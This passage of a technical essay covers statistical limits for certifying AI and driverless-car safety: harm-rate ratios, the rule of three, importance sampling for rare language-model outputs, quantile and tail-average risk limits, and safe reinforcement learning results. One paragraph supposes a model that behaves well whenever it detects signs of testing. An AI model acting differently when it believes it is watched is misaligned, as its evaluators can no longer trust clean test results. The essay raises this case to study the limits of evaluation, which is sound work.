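To estimate how many times more often the candidate causes harm than the baseline does, a developer divides the candidate's measured harm rate by the baseline's. If the baseline caused no harm in the test, this means dividing by zero.

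Suppose the candidate and the baseline each get through 100,000 conversations without harm. Their true harm rates could be equal, but the candidate's could also be one in 100,000 and the baseline's one in a billion. The candidate's rate would then be 10,000 times the baseline's, yet both tests would still be clean about 37% of the time. Longer clean tests lower the upper bound on each rate, but they don't limit how large the ratio between the rates could be.

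A common workaround is to add half a harm to each count. For two tests of equal length that found no harms, this gives an estimated ratio of 1 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 50. The interval depends almost entirely on the arbitrary fraction added. Adding a tenth of a harm instead raises its upper end to about 6,400.

Even a candidate that causes no harm can't be shown to meet the limit until the baseline has caused several harms. If both are tested on the same number of conversations, a candidate exactly at the limit of R = 1.5 would cause 60% of all harms on average. If the tests find three harms, the chance that the baseline caused all of them is 0.4³ = 6.4% for such a candidate, which is too high for 95% confidence. With four harms, the chance falls to 2.6%. At a baseline rate of one in a million, it takes about 4 million conversations with the baseline to see four harms.

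A limit with a fixed part can be shown to be met even when the baseline harm rate is very low. The illustrative release rule allowed a harm rate of 0.00001 however safe the baseline was, so 300,000 conversations without harm would certify the candidate. But they would not show that the candidate's harm rate is within 1.5 times the baseline's.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a well-documented case of this problem. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. If they caused no deaths, they would need to travel 275 million miles to show this with 95% confidence, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take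 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A real fleet will eventually be involved in deaths, so proving that it is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. If their rate were only 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

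Kalra and Paddock note that fewer miles might be enough if society accepted cars that were slightly worse than human drivers. If the limit were 1.2 times the human rate and the cars were again 20% safer than people, the gap between the cars' true rate and the limit would double. That would cut the required distance to a quarter, or about 2.8 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to the figure of 275 million miles, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison in its cities.

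For more frequent harms, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. The exact upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true rate is at most about 13% of the human one. Three crashes are enough to show a lower rate because the difference is so large.

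The same data show that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, which its table lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large improvement over human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, which have to report their crashes but not their miles.

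This evidence became available after the cars were in public use, and it doesn't show that the next software version will be as safe. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. It approves each new version through a separate set of tests. An AI developer who replaces a model every few months has the same problem, because experience with the old model doesn't show that the new one is safe.

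### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. The developer tests the model under conditions where failures are much more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose each prompt that triggers a failure is 10,000 times more common in the test than in real use. Each failure in the test then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts trigger failures, the weighted total is 0.001 failures, and the estimated rate in real use is 0.001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

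In the ideal case, every failure becomes more common by the same factor. If failures then occur in 1% of test conversations, about 7,400 conversations per model could replace the 75 million needed for a ratio of 1.5.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate these probabilities on small models with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model chose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values with about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. One version starts from a random input and repeatedly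 swaps single words for ones that make the target output more likely.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* later applied importance sampling to harmful answers from larger models. Its estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to reliably estimate failure rates much below one in several thousand, so the comparison does not show that the method works at one in a million.

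The main danger is a kind of failure that the altered test does not make more common. Suppose a model fails in two equally likely ways, and the test makes only one of them frequent. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain no example of the other, so the estimate will be half the true rate and nothing in the data will show the error. The method is still correct on average, but only because a sample that includes the missing failure gives it a very large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse.

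Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a separate test distribution. The model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses at intervals to shift effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activity. In such methods, an answer copied ten times passes a tenth of its weight to each copy, which keeps the total correct. This reduces the work without training another model, but if the internal activity doesn't help predict a failure, the method is little better than ordinary sampling at finding it.

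### Estimating failures that no test has found

Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work back to the input. The probability of a particular code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

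Another method records the model's internal activity just before the output for many ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare output. With 65,000 records, this gives more than 4 billion combinations.

The method beat ordinary sampling but was less accurate than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but the procedure ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this difference can bias the estimate. More samples would not remove such a bias.

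Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries instead. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if no harmful answer has yet appeared. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a scale chosen using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. A straight line on this scale means that the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks toward zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

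For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the number of zeros in the odds has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the forecast is one in 100 for 10,000 queries and one in 10 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

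These forecasts are useful warnings, but they cannot replace a 95% upper limit, which is too low at most 5% of the time. They also assume that the pattern in the ten riskiest queries continues. If one query in a million contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain no sign of it.

How accurate an estimate must be depends on the limit. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still show that a model meets an absolute cap if it is a thousand times below the cap. An estimate with that much error cannot show that a candidate is within 1.5 times the baseline. Some of the error might cancel if the method misjudges both models in the same way, but the developer would have to show that the method does this.

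### When the test differs from real use

All of these methods, including the rule of three, estimate the harm rate for the prompts that the test represents. Suppose real use makes some prompts more common than the test does, by a factor of at most K. Then

harm rate in real use ≤ K × harm rate in the test.

After n clean conversations, the upper limit on the harm rate in real use is therefore about 3K/n. With K = 20, 3,000 clean conversations show only that the rate in real use is below 2%, rather than below 0.1%. Errors of this size occur in practice. The forecast by Williams and colleagues for GPT-5.4's browser tool was about 20 times too low.

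Recent conversations with an existing model make K smaller, but they can't fully represent what people will ask a new one. Jones and colleagues, who did not study this mismatch, note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that new abilities attract new uses. They suggest continuing the forecasts after release with real queries, which reduces the mismatch but comes too late for a harm that must never happen.

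If a model can recognise a test, K may have no upper limit. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of testing, and it detects them in 99% of test conversations. Of 3,000 clean conversations, only 30 show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its harm rate is about 10%. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper limit, even though the developer sees the same clean record.

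Wu and Hilton discuss testing a model on such a wide range of inputs that every prompt it could meet in use has at least a small chance of appearing. The model could not then rely on any prompt appearing only in real use. But if the wide test makes some real prompts a million times rarer, testers would have to show a harm rate below one in a trillion in the test to show that the rate in use is below one in a million. With ordinary sampling, that would take 3 trillion conversations without harm.

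Estimates from internal activity are still worth pursuing, despite their weaker results so far, because they do not depend on finding the prompt that sets off the failure. The definition of harm would also have to be very demanding. Across many strange inputs, a harmless model might accidentally produce something that looks dangerous, and with a limit of one in a trillion, even a few such accidents would make it fail the test.

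## Quantile limits: how often a loss may be exceeded

Unlike a limit on the harm rate, a quantile limit takes some account of severity. It sets a size of loss, ℓ, and limits how often a system may exceed it:

Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ α

With ℓ = $100 and α = 1%, at most one use in a hundred may cost more than $100. Engineers call this a chance constraint. In finance, people usually express the same limit through the 99% quantile of the loss, also called the value at risk. This is the smallest amount such that at least 99% of uses cost that much or less, so the limit holds exactly when the 99% quantile is at most $100.

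A limit on a quantile restricts how often a loss may exceed that limit, but a limit on the average does not. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a wireless network whose average delay is under 30 milliseconds although two of its users wait longer. Limiting the 90% quantile of the delay to 30 milliseconds ensures that at most 10% of users wait longer than that.

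The guarantee limits how often losses exceed ℓ, but not how large those losses are. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a week and 92.5% of them must have a toxicity score below 0.05, the other 750,000 can have any score.

### Comparing a candidate with its baseline

The relative version of the limit is

q1 ≤ q0 + m,

where q0 and q1 are the (1 − α) quantiles of the baseline's and the candidate's losses, and m is a fixed margin. If 99% of uses cost at most $100 with the baseline and m is $20, then 99% must cost at most $120 with the candidate.

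Like a limit on average harm, this version can miss a shift of losses from one group to another, such as from Welsh speakers to Polish speakers. To catch this, a developer can measure how much the loss rises on each prompt and limit the share of prompts where it rises too far.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses such a limit to keep a model safe during fine-tuning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a known safe answer. It may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples. A rise of 0.1 makes the safe answer about 10% less likely. The paper also proves that limiting the average rise would not control this share. For example, if the average rise is 0.01, the loss can still rise by more than 0.1 on almost 10% of the examples, or on a higher share if it falls on others.

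### The blind spot near zero

Suppose the baseline causes harm in 0.1% of 10 million weekly conversations, and each harm costs $10. Since 99.9% of conversations cost nothing, the 99% quantile of cost per conversation is zero. It is also zero for every candidate in the table, so they would all pass even a relative limit that allows no increase over the baseline.

| System | Harm rate | Cost of each harm | 99% quantile | Damage a week |
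|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | $10 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Candidate with more frequent harms | 1% | $10 | $0 | $1 million |
| Candidate with more severe harms | 0.1% | $10,000 | $0 | $100 million |
| Candidate with both | 1% | $10,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

The 99% quantile stays at zero until the harm rate exceeds 1%. If the baseline's harm rate is below 1%, the relative limit with no margin is therefore an absolute cap of 1% on the candidate's harm rate. Adding a margin weakens the limit. With m = $10, a candidate that caused a $10 harm in every conversation would pass.

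Choosing a smaller α helps only partly. At the 99.9% quantile, the candidate with more frequent harms fails because its loss is $10 and the baseline's is zero, but the candidate with more severe harms still passes. At the 99.95% quantile, the baseline's loss is $10, so the limit rejects the candidate with $10,000 harms but passes the one whose $10 harms are ten times as frequent as the baseline's.

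Checking every quantile would block all three candidates. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this idea, replacing the usual limit on average loss with first-order stochastic dominance. Here, that means the candidate may not exceed any given size of loss more often than the baseline does. This includes a loss of zero, so the harm rate may not rise at all. This is much stricter than a limit on one quantile, and a finite test cannot fully confirm it because some quantiles will always be too extreme for the test to measure.

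### Why 299 clean samples are enough

A single quantile is easier to certify. The rule of three applies again, with a loss above ℓ in place of a harm. If more than 1% of a candidate's uses cost more than ℓ, the chance that n independent test conversations all stay within ℓ is less than 0.99^n. To keep that chance to 5% or less, the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

If 299 test conversations all have a loss of ℓ or less, the developer can be 95% confident that the 99% quantile of the loss is at most ℓ. A test plan that allows one loss above ℓ needs 473 conversations for the same confidence, and a plan that allows two needs 628.

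The same calculation works when nobody has fixed ℓ in advance. The largest of 299 observed losses is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the 99% quantile. Statisticians call a value picked by its rank in a sorted sample an order statistic.

This argument holds for loss distributions of any shape, and the quantile exists even when the average loss is infinite. Suppose a loss is $2 half the time, $4 a quarter of the time, $8 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possible size adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite, but the 99% quantile is $128.

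An evaluator also doesn't need to know how bad the worst cases are. A test conversation that leads to a disaster counts as one loss above ℓ, whether the disaster would cost $1 million or $1 billion. This is useful when the cost of a disaster is mostly guesswork, but it also means that a quantile limit doesn't restrict how large the losses above ℓ can be.

### Choosing among several systems

A developer often has several versions of a system and wants the best one that meets the limit. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, developed a procedure for this:

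1. Run each version on the same kind of test data and sort its losses from smallest to largest.
2. For each rank, calculate a share of all uses that should cost no more than the loss at that rank. Choose these shares so that all of them hold together at the required confidence level.
3. Join the results into a staircase that bounds the whole loss distribution.
4. Read the quantile off the staircase, and keep the version with the lowest result.

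The shares in step 2 are the same for every loss distribution, because the fraction of the population below the i-th smallest of n randomly drawn losses behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. To compare k versions, the procedure divides the permitted error η by k, so that the overall chance of a bad version passing by luck stays within η.

Snell and colleagues tested the procedure on a model that lists the objects in a photograph, with losses between 0 and 1. The staircase guaranteed a quantile of at most 0.179. A single order statistic gave a slightly tighter guarantee of 0.166, when the actual quantile on new photographs was 0.132. A bound derived from the average loss guaranteed only 0.968, close to the maximum possible loss. The staircase guarantee is slightly looser than the order statistic's, but it still holds if an auditor chooses a different quantile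 after the test.

Zollo and colleagues used this procedure to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 queries and required 92.5% of answers to score at most 0.05 for toxicity. The prompt with the most helpful answers broke this limit. When they ranked its answers from least to most toxic, the one at the 92.5% mark suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The most helpful prompt that met the limit had a harmless answer at that mark, which explained what a honky-tonk is. With that prompt, the model refused the roller-coaster question.

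They also tried to carry a guarantee over from ordinary queries to deliberately hostile ones. The bound calculated from ordinary queries put the median toxicity at 0.00078 or less, but the actual median on hostile queries was 0.00083. They then corrected the bound by giving more weight to the ordinary queries that most resemble hostile ones. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the actual median. The correction also assumes that the same query is equally likely to produce a toxic answer in both settings.

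### Newer methods

Toxicity scores usually come from another model, which may disagree with people. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model writes several answers and discards those whose automated score is above a cutoff. A sample of human ratings determines the cutoff, so that the limit applies to what people consider toxic. If no answer remains, the model declines to respond. The guarantee holds even if the automated scores are badly wrong, but the model will then discard more good answers. The proof covers only the case where the number of rated prompts grows without limit.

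That condition matters when there are few samples. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on tail averages with 200 calibration examples, and it met the limit in only about 84% of trials, too few for the required confidence. The older methods from Snell and colleagues met the limit in every trial, but they were so conservative that their outputs were less useful. In a task that required listing the objects in a photograph without missing too many, they included about seven labels per photograph when about three would have been enough.

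In Shi and colleagues' own method, n sorted losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and every way of distributing the next batch of losses among the bins is equally likely. The method treats each future loss as if it were the largest in its bin, calculates the risk for many arrangements, and sets a bound that covers the required share of them. In the photograph task, the average gap between the permitted and actual risk fell from 0.309 to 0.066 for a measure that averages a range of quantiles. The guarantee applies to a batch of a stated size, which was 500 in the experiments, so a developer who wants a guarantee for millions of uses has to calculate the bound for a batch that large.

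Other work checks the limit while the system is in use. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability that a model makes something up in response to a particular prompt. The system samples several answers and updates its estimate after each one. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the one it uses is wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, so the system can stop sampling once it has enough evidence.

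### Quantile limits do not add up

Suppose two independent services each have a 0.9% chance per year of a disaster costing $1 billion. Treating a year of operation as one use, each has a 99% quantile of zero and passes a 1% limit. The chance that at least one of them has a disaster is

1 − 0.991² = 1.8%.

Together they fail the limit because their combined 99% quantile is $1 billion. A company with 100 such services would have about a 60% chance of at least one disaster a year, even though each service passes on its own.

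Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them:

- If one position never loses less than another, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

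The last property, subadditivity, means that a merger does not create risk. Quantiles have the other three properties but not this one, since in the example two risks of zero combine into a risk of $1 billion.

This makes the limit easy to evade. A developer whose system has a 1.8% chance of disaster could split it into two services, each with a 0.9% chance, and get both approved. The limit can also favor services that fail together. If both services ran on the same model and always failed together, the chance of any disaster would fall to 0.9%, and the pair would pass. The average number of disasters would be the same as if the services failed independently, but a double disaster would be about 111 times as likely.

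A company can prevent the total from growing by dividing α among its services. If each of two services may exceed its loss limit with a probability of at most 0.5%, the chance that at least one does is at most 1%, whether or not their failures are related. With 100 services, each would be allowed 0.01%, and certifying that would take about 30,000 clean samples per service instead of 299.

*Subadditivity re–examined* found, using theory and simulations, that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications in finance, so lack of coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. This is plausible for a portfolio whose value moves a little every day. For example, when losses follow a bell curve, the 99% quantile is always subadditive. The counterexample depends on losses that are usually zero and occasionally enormous, as with a well-tested AI system that has a rare,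 serious failure.

Bank regulators eventually abandoned value at risk as the basis for capital requirements, the funds that banks must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), written after the financial crisis, objected mainly that value at risk could not capture the size of extreme losses, and that the way banks calculated it had encouraged them to take on risks of such losses. A bank could, for instance, sell insurance against an event with a 0.9% probability and collect the premiums without raising its 99% quantile.

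The Committee proposed replacing the 99% quantile with the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, which it calls expected shortfall. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change and kept it in its later *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the average. But for the two services, expected shortfall puts the risk of each at $360 million instead of zero, and the risk of the pair at $720 million.

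## Tail-average limits: how bad the worst cases may be

Unlike a quantile limit, a tail-average limit takes account of how large the worst losses are. It caps the average loss over the worst fraction α of uses, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR ≤ ℓ

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts a task 100 times. Ninety episodes have a cost of zero and ten have a cost of 100, so the average cost is 10. At α = 0.1, the tail average is the average cost of the ten worst episodes, which is 100. With a budget of 25, the agent would meet a limit on the average cost or on the 90% quantile, which is zero, but its tail average would be four times the budget.

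### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the tail average is the smallest value that this expression takes for any number t:

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α

max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't, and t is a guess at where the worst fraction α begins. Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about Pr(L > t) / α from the second, so the total falls while more than a fraction α of losses exceed t. In the example, the total is 0 + 10 / 0.1 = 100 at t = 0, 50 + 5 / 0.1 = 100 at t = 50, and 150 at t = 150. The minimum total is 100.

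Every t gives an upper bound on the tail average, so a developer can prove that a system meets the limit by finding one t for which the expression is at most ℓ. In training, the developer can adjust t together with the system, without calculating the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the formula for investment portfolios, where the quantile is hard to minimise because it can have many local minima. If each loss is a convex function of the portfolio, every local minimum of the tail average is also a global minimum. Neural networks lack this advantage because their losses are not convex.

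### Equal losses and wrong definitions

The worst fraction α may include only some of a group of equal losses. Uryasev's *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)* compares a portfolio of stocks with a market index over 600 days. At α = 10%, the tail average covers the worst 60 days. The portfolio fell behind the index by more than 0.154% on 54 days and by exactly 0.154% on another 14, so the tail average includes all 54 of the worse days and six of the 14.

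When AI harms are rare, most uses cost nothing, so the group of equal losses is very large. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 causes a harm that costs $100, and α is 1%. Out of 100,000 conversations, the worst 1% are 100 harmful ones and 900 that cost nothing. The tail average is therefore $10, while the overall average is $0.10 and the 99% quantile is zero.

A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. In this example, the quantile is zero and no loss is below it, so the shortcut averages every loss and gives $0.10. Averaging only the losses strictly above the quantile gives $100. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, note that such definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*,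 show that the correct value lies between the results of the two shortcuts and that neither is coherent.

The first shortcut would bring back the loophole in quantile limits. In the earlier example, two services could each cause a $1 billion disaster. At α = 1%, the shortcut would give each service a risk of $9 million, but the pair a risk of just over $1 billion. The correct definition gives each service a risk of $900 million.

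The mistake appears in recent work. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which describes a method for training safe agents, equates the first shortcut with the tail average. In the $100 example, this would understate the risk by a factor of 100. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) starts from the same shortcut but notes that the minimisation formula is valid even when losses are not continuous.

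### When harm is rarer than α

If the harm rate is at most α, the worst fraction α of uses includes every harm. The whole expected loss then falls within that fraction, so

CVaR = E[L] / α.

A tail-average limit of ℓ is then the same as a limit of α × ℓ on the expected loss. In the example, capping the tail average at $10 means capping the average loss at 10 cents per conversation. All the systems in the table have an average loss of 10 cents.

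| Harm rate | Cost of each harm | Tail average at α = 1% | Tail average at α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 1% | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 0.0001% | $100,000 | $10 | $1,000 |

At α = 1%, the tail average is the same for the last four systems, although their harms range from $10 to $100,000. At α = 0.01%, only the last two still share a tail average. A developer learns more from a tail average than from the expected loss only if α is below the harm rate, so choosing α requires a rough estimate of that rate.

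The tail average also adds information when ordinary uses have losses of different sizes. Suppose every answer from one chatbot has a toxicity of 0.02, while 99% of another's answers have a toxicity of 0.01 and the rest have a toxicity of 1. Their averages are almost equal, but at α = 1% their tail averages are 0.02 and 1. Reward-model scores also vary from answer to answer, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of answers.

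A tail average reflects harms that are too rare to affect a quantile. In the earlier comparison of a baseline with three more harmful candidates, the 99% quantile was zero for all four systems. Their tail averages at α = 1% are $1 for the baseline and $10, $1,000 and $10,000 for the candidates. A relative limit that allows no increase over the baseline would block all three candidates.

A relative limit with a margin behaves like the additive limit when harm is rare. If the candidate's tail average may exceed the baseline's by $20 at α = 1%, its average loss may rise by 20 cents per conversation. In a service with 10 million conversations a week, that allows $2 million of extra damage a week, even if the baseline caused almost none. A limit on the ratio of the tail averages becomes a multiplicative limit on the expected loss.

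### What a clean test shows

The quantile limit needed only 299 clean conversations at α = 1%. A tail-average limit needs many more because a rare loss could be very large. If n conversations cost nothing and no loss can exceed W, the rule of three gives, with 95% confidence,

CVaR ≤ 3W / (n × α).

With n = 299 and α = 1%, this bound is about W, which the tail average can't exceed anyway. To show that the tail average is at most $100 when a single loss could reach $1 million, a developer needs 3 million clean conversations. If losses have no upper limit, no number of clean conversations is enough.

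Training on the tail average also uses samples inefficiently. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple sampling discards everything outside the worst fraction α. At α = 1%, training uses only ten answers from a batch of 1,000. The paper's method samples low-reward answers more often.

### Robots that exceed their budget

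Tetteh and Fleming measured tail averages in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to earn a high total reward while keeping its average cost within a budget. They used simulated robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost at each step where it violates a safety rule, for example by entering a hazard. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

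The table shows the results of five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, the only navigation task on which they compared all five.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Tail average | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |

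On two other navigation tasks, the tail averages ranged from 9.8 to 18.2 times the budget. Despite the paper's title, most of these agents were not safe on average either. Only CPO met the budget on average, and it earned little return.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail under control with stricter constraints. They made 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, using four approaches:

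- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict which situations lead to violations, and the training gave more weight to safety there.
- In four runs, the agent could see how much of its budget was left and received a penalty for overspending.
- In 12 runs, the penalty for costs depended on the spread or tail average of the ten most recent training episodes.
- In nine runs, the agent predicted a whole distribution of future costs for each action, and the penalty depended on the upper end of that distribution.

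All four approaches failed. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the tail average on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. An agent could therefore make almost no progress on its task and still be unsafe. However, only 17 agents went through the 100-episode test, including one trained without a constraint. The other evidence comes from training logs, some of which record only average costs, and each run used a single random seed.

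The results were much better in locomotion tasks, where a robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, a method that penalises the predicted worst quarter of costs and explores actions that might combine high reward with low cost. It met the tail limit in every run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it met the limit in four of five runs, and the tail average in the failed run was 28.3. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, OQ-SAC's tail average was zero, compared with 597 for SAC-Lagrangian, and it earned 88% of SAC-Lagrangian's average return.

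But these tasks did not require a tail-based method. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised the average cost also passed every run on the two tasks where it was tested. So did SAC-Lagrangian in single runs with its average-cost target lowered to 10 or 5. A lower target can work because the tail average never exceeds E[L] / α, as setting t = 0 in the minimisation formula shows. At α = 0.1, an average cost of 2.5 therefore guarantees a tail average of at most 25. The targets of 10 and 5 were too high to guarantee this, but the runs still passed.

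OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks in the main comparison. On PointPush1, its average cost was 20 and its tail average was 204, about ten times as high. Ten is the largest ratio possible at α = 0.1, so almost all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a developer can control the tail without losing return when an agent often produces episodes that are both safe and successful. With OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode stayed within budget, and the median return was high. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

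An agent can stay within budget in most episodes and still far exceed it in the rest. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the tail average was 116. The other six episodes must therefore have had an average cost between 177 and 194. This agent also earned almost no return.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not establish it. Every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task, so some other difference between locomotion and navigation could explain the results. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards, they used one seed and found no safe setting. Most results come from three training runs, and each tail average is based on ten episodes.

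### Calibrating a language model's answers

A developer can also control the tail average without retraining. The method of Chen and colleagues, which discards answers whose automated toxicity score is above a cutoff, applies to tail averages as well as quantiles. To choose the cutoff, the developer follows these steps:

1. Have the model write several answers to each of n prompts, and have people rate all of them.
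2. For each possible cutoff, find the worst human rating among the answers that survive it on each prompt. If none survive, the rating is zero.
3. Average the worst fraction α of these ratings across prompts, and add a margin of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
4. Starting from the strictest cutoff, loosen it for as long as the result stays at or below ℓ.

Loosening the cutoff can only add answers, so the worst rating on a prompt never improves. The developer can therefore stop at the first cutoff that fails, without a further correction for having tried many. The limit then holds no matter which of the remaining answers the model gives, because the calibration used the worst one.

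As with quantiles, the guarantee that the true tail average is at most ℓ at confidence 1 − η holds only in the limit of many rated prompts. The proof also assumes that ratings are bounded and have a continuous distribution. The second assumption fails if many prompts have a rating of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues describe two methods that work with a finite number of prompts but give a more cautious upper bound.

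The researchers tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts, with answers from the language model LLaMA 2 7B. An existing toxicity classifier rated the answers in place of people, and a copy retrained on biased data supplied the automated scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They used 60% of the prompts to choose the cutoff and the rest to check it.

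All three versions kept the tail average within the limit. The main version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable answer. Producing one also took fewer attempts when the automated scores agreed better with the simulated human ratings.

The smallest α in the experiment was 10%, which left about 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts in the tail. At α = 0.01%, the tail would contain less than one prompt. The experiment therefore supports using the method for fairly common toxicity but not for rare disasters.

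### Stochastic dominance and spectral risk

A spectral risk measure generalizes the tail average by letting the developer choose the weights. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the loss, with weights that add up to 1 and never decrease towards the worst outcomes. Equal weights on all quantiles give the ordinary average. A weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α, and zero elsewhere, gives the tail average. A single quantile is not a spectral risk measure because it gives no weight to worse outcomes.

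Under first-order stochastic dominance, none of the candidate's quantiles is higher than the baseline's, so no spectral risk measure is higher either, whatever weights the developer chooses. RAD, the training method that Chittepu and colleagues based on this idea, uses a weaker condition that is easier to train with. With q0(u) and q1(u) as the baseline's and candidate's losses at quantile u, and w(u) as the weight, it requires

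sum over u of w(u) × max(q0(u) − q1(u), 0) ≥ κ.

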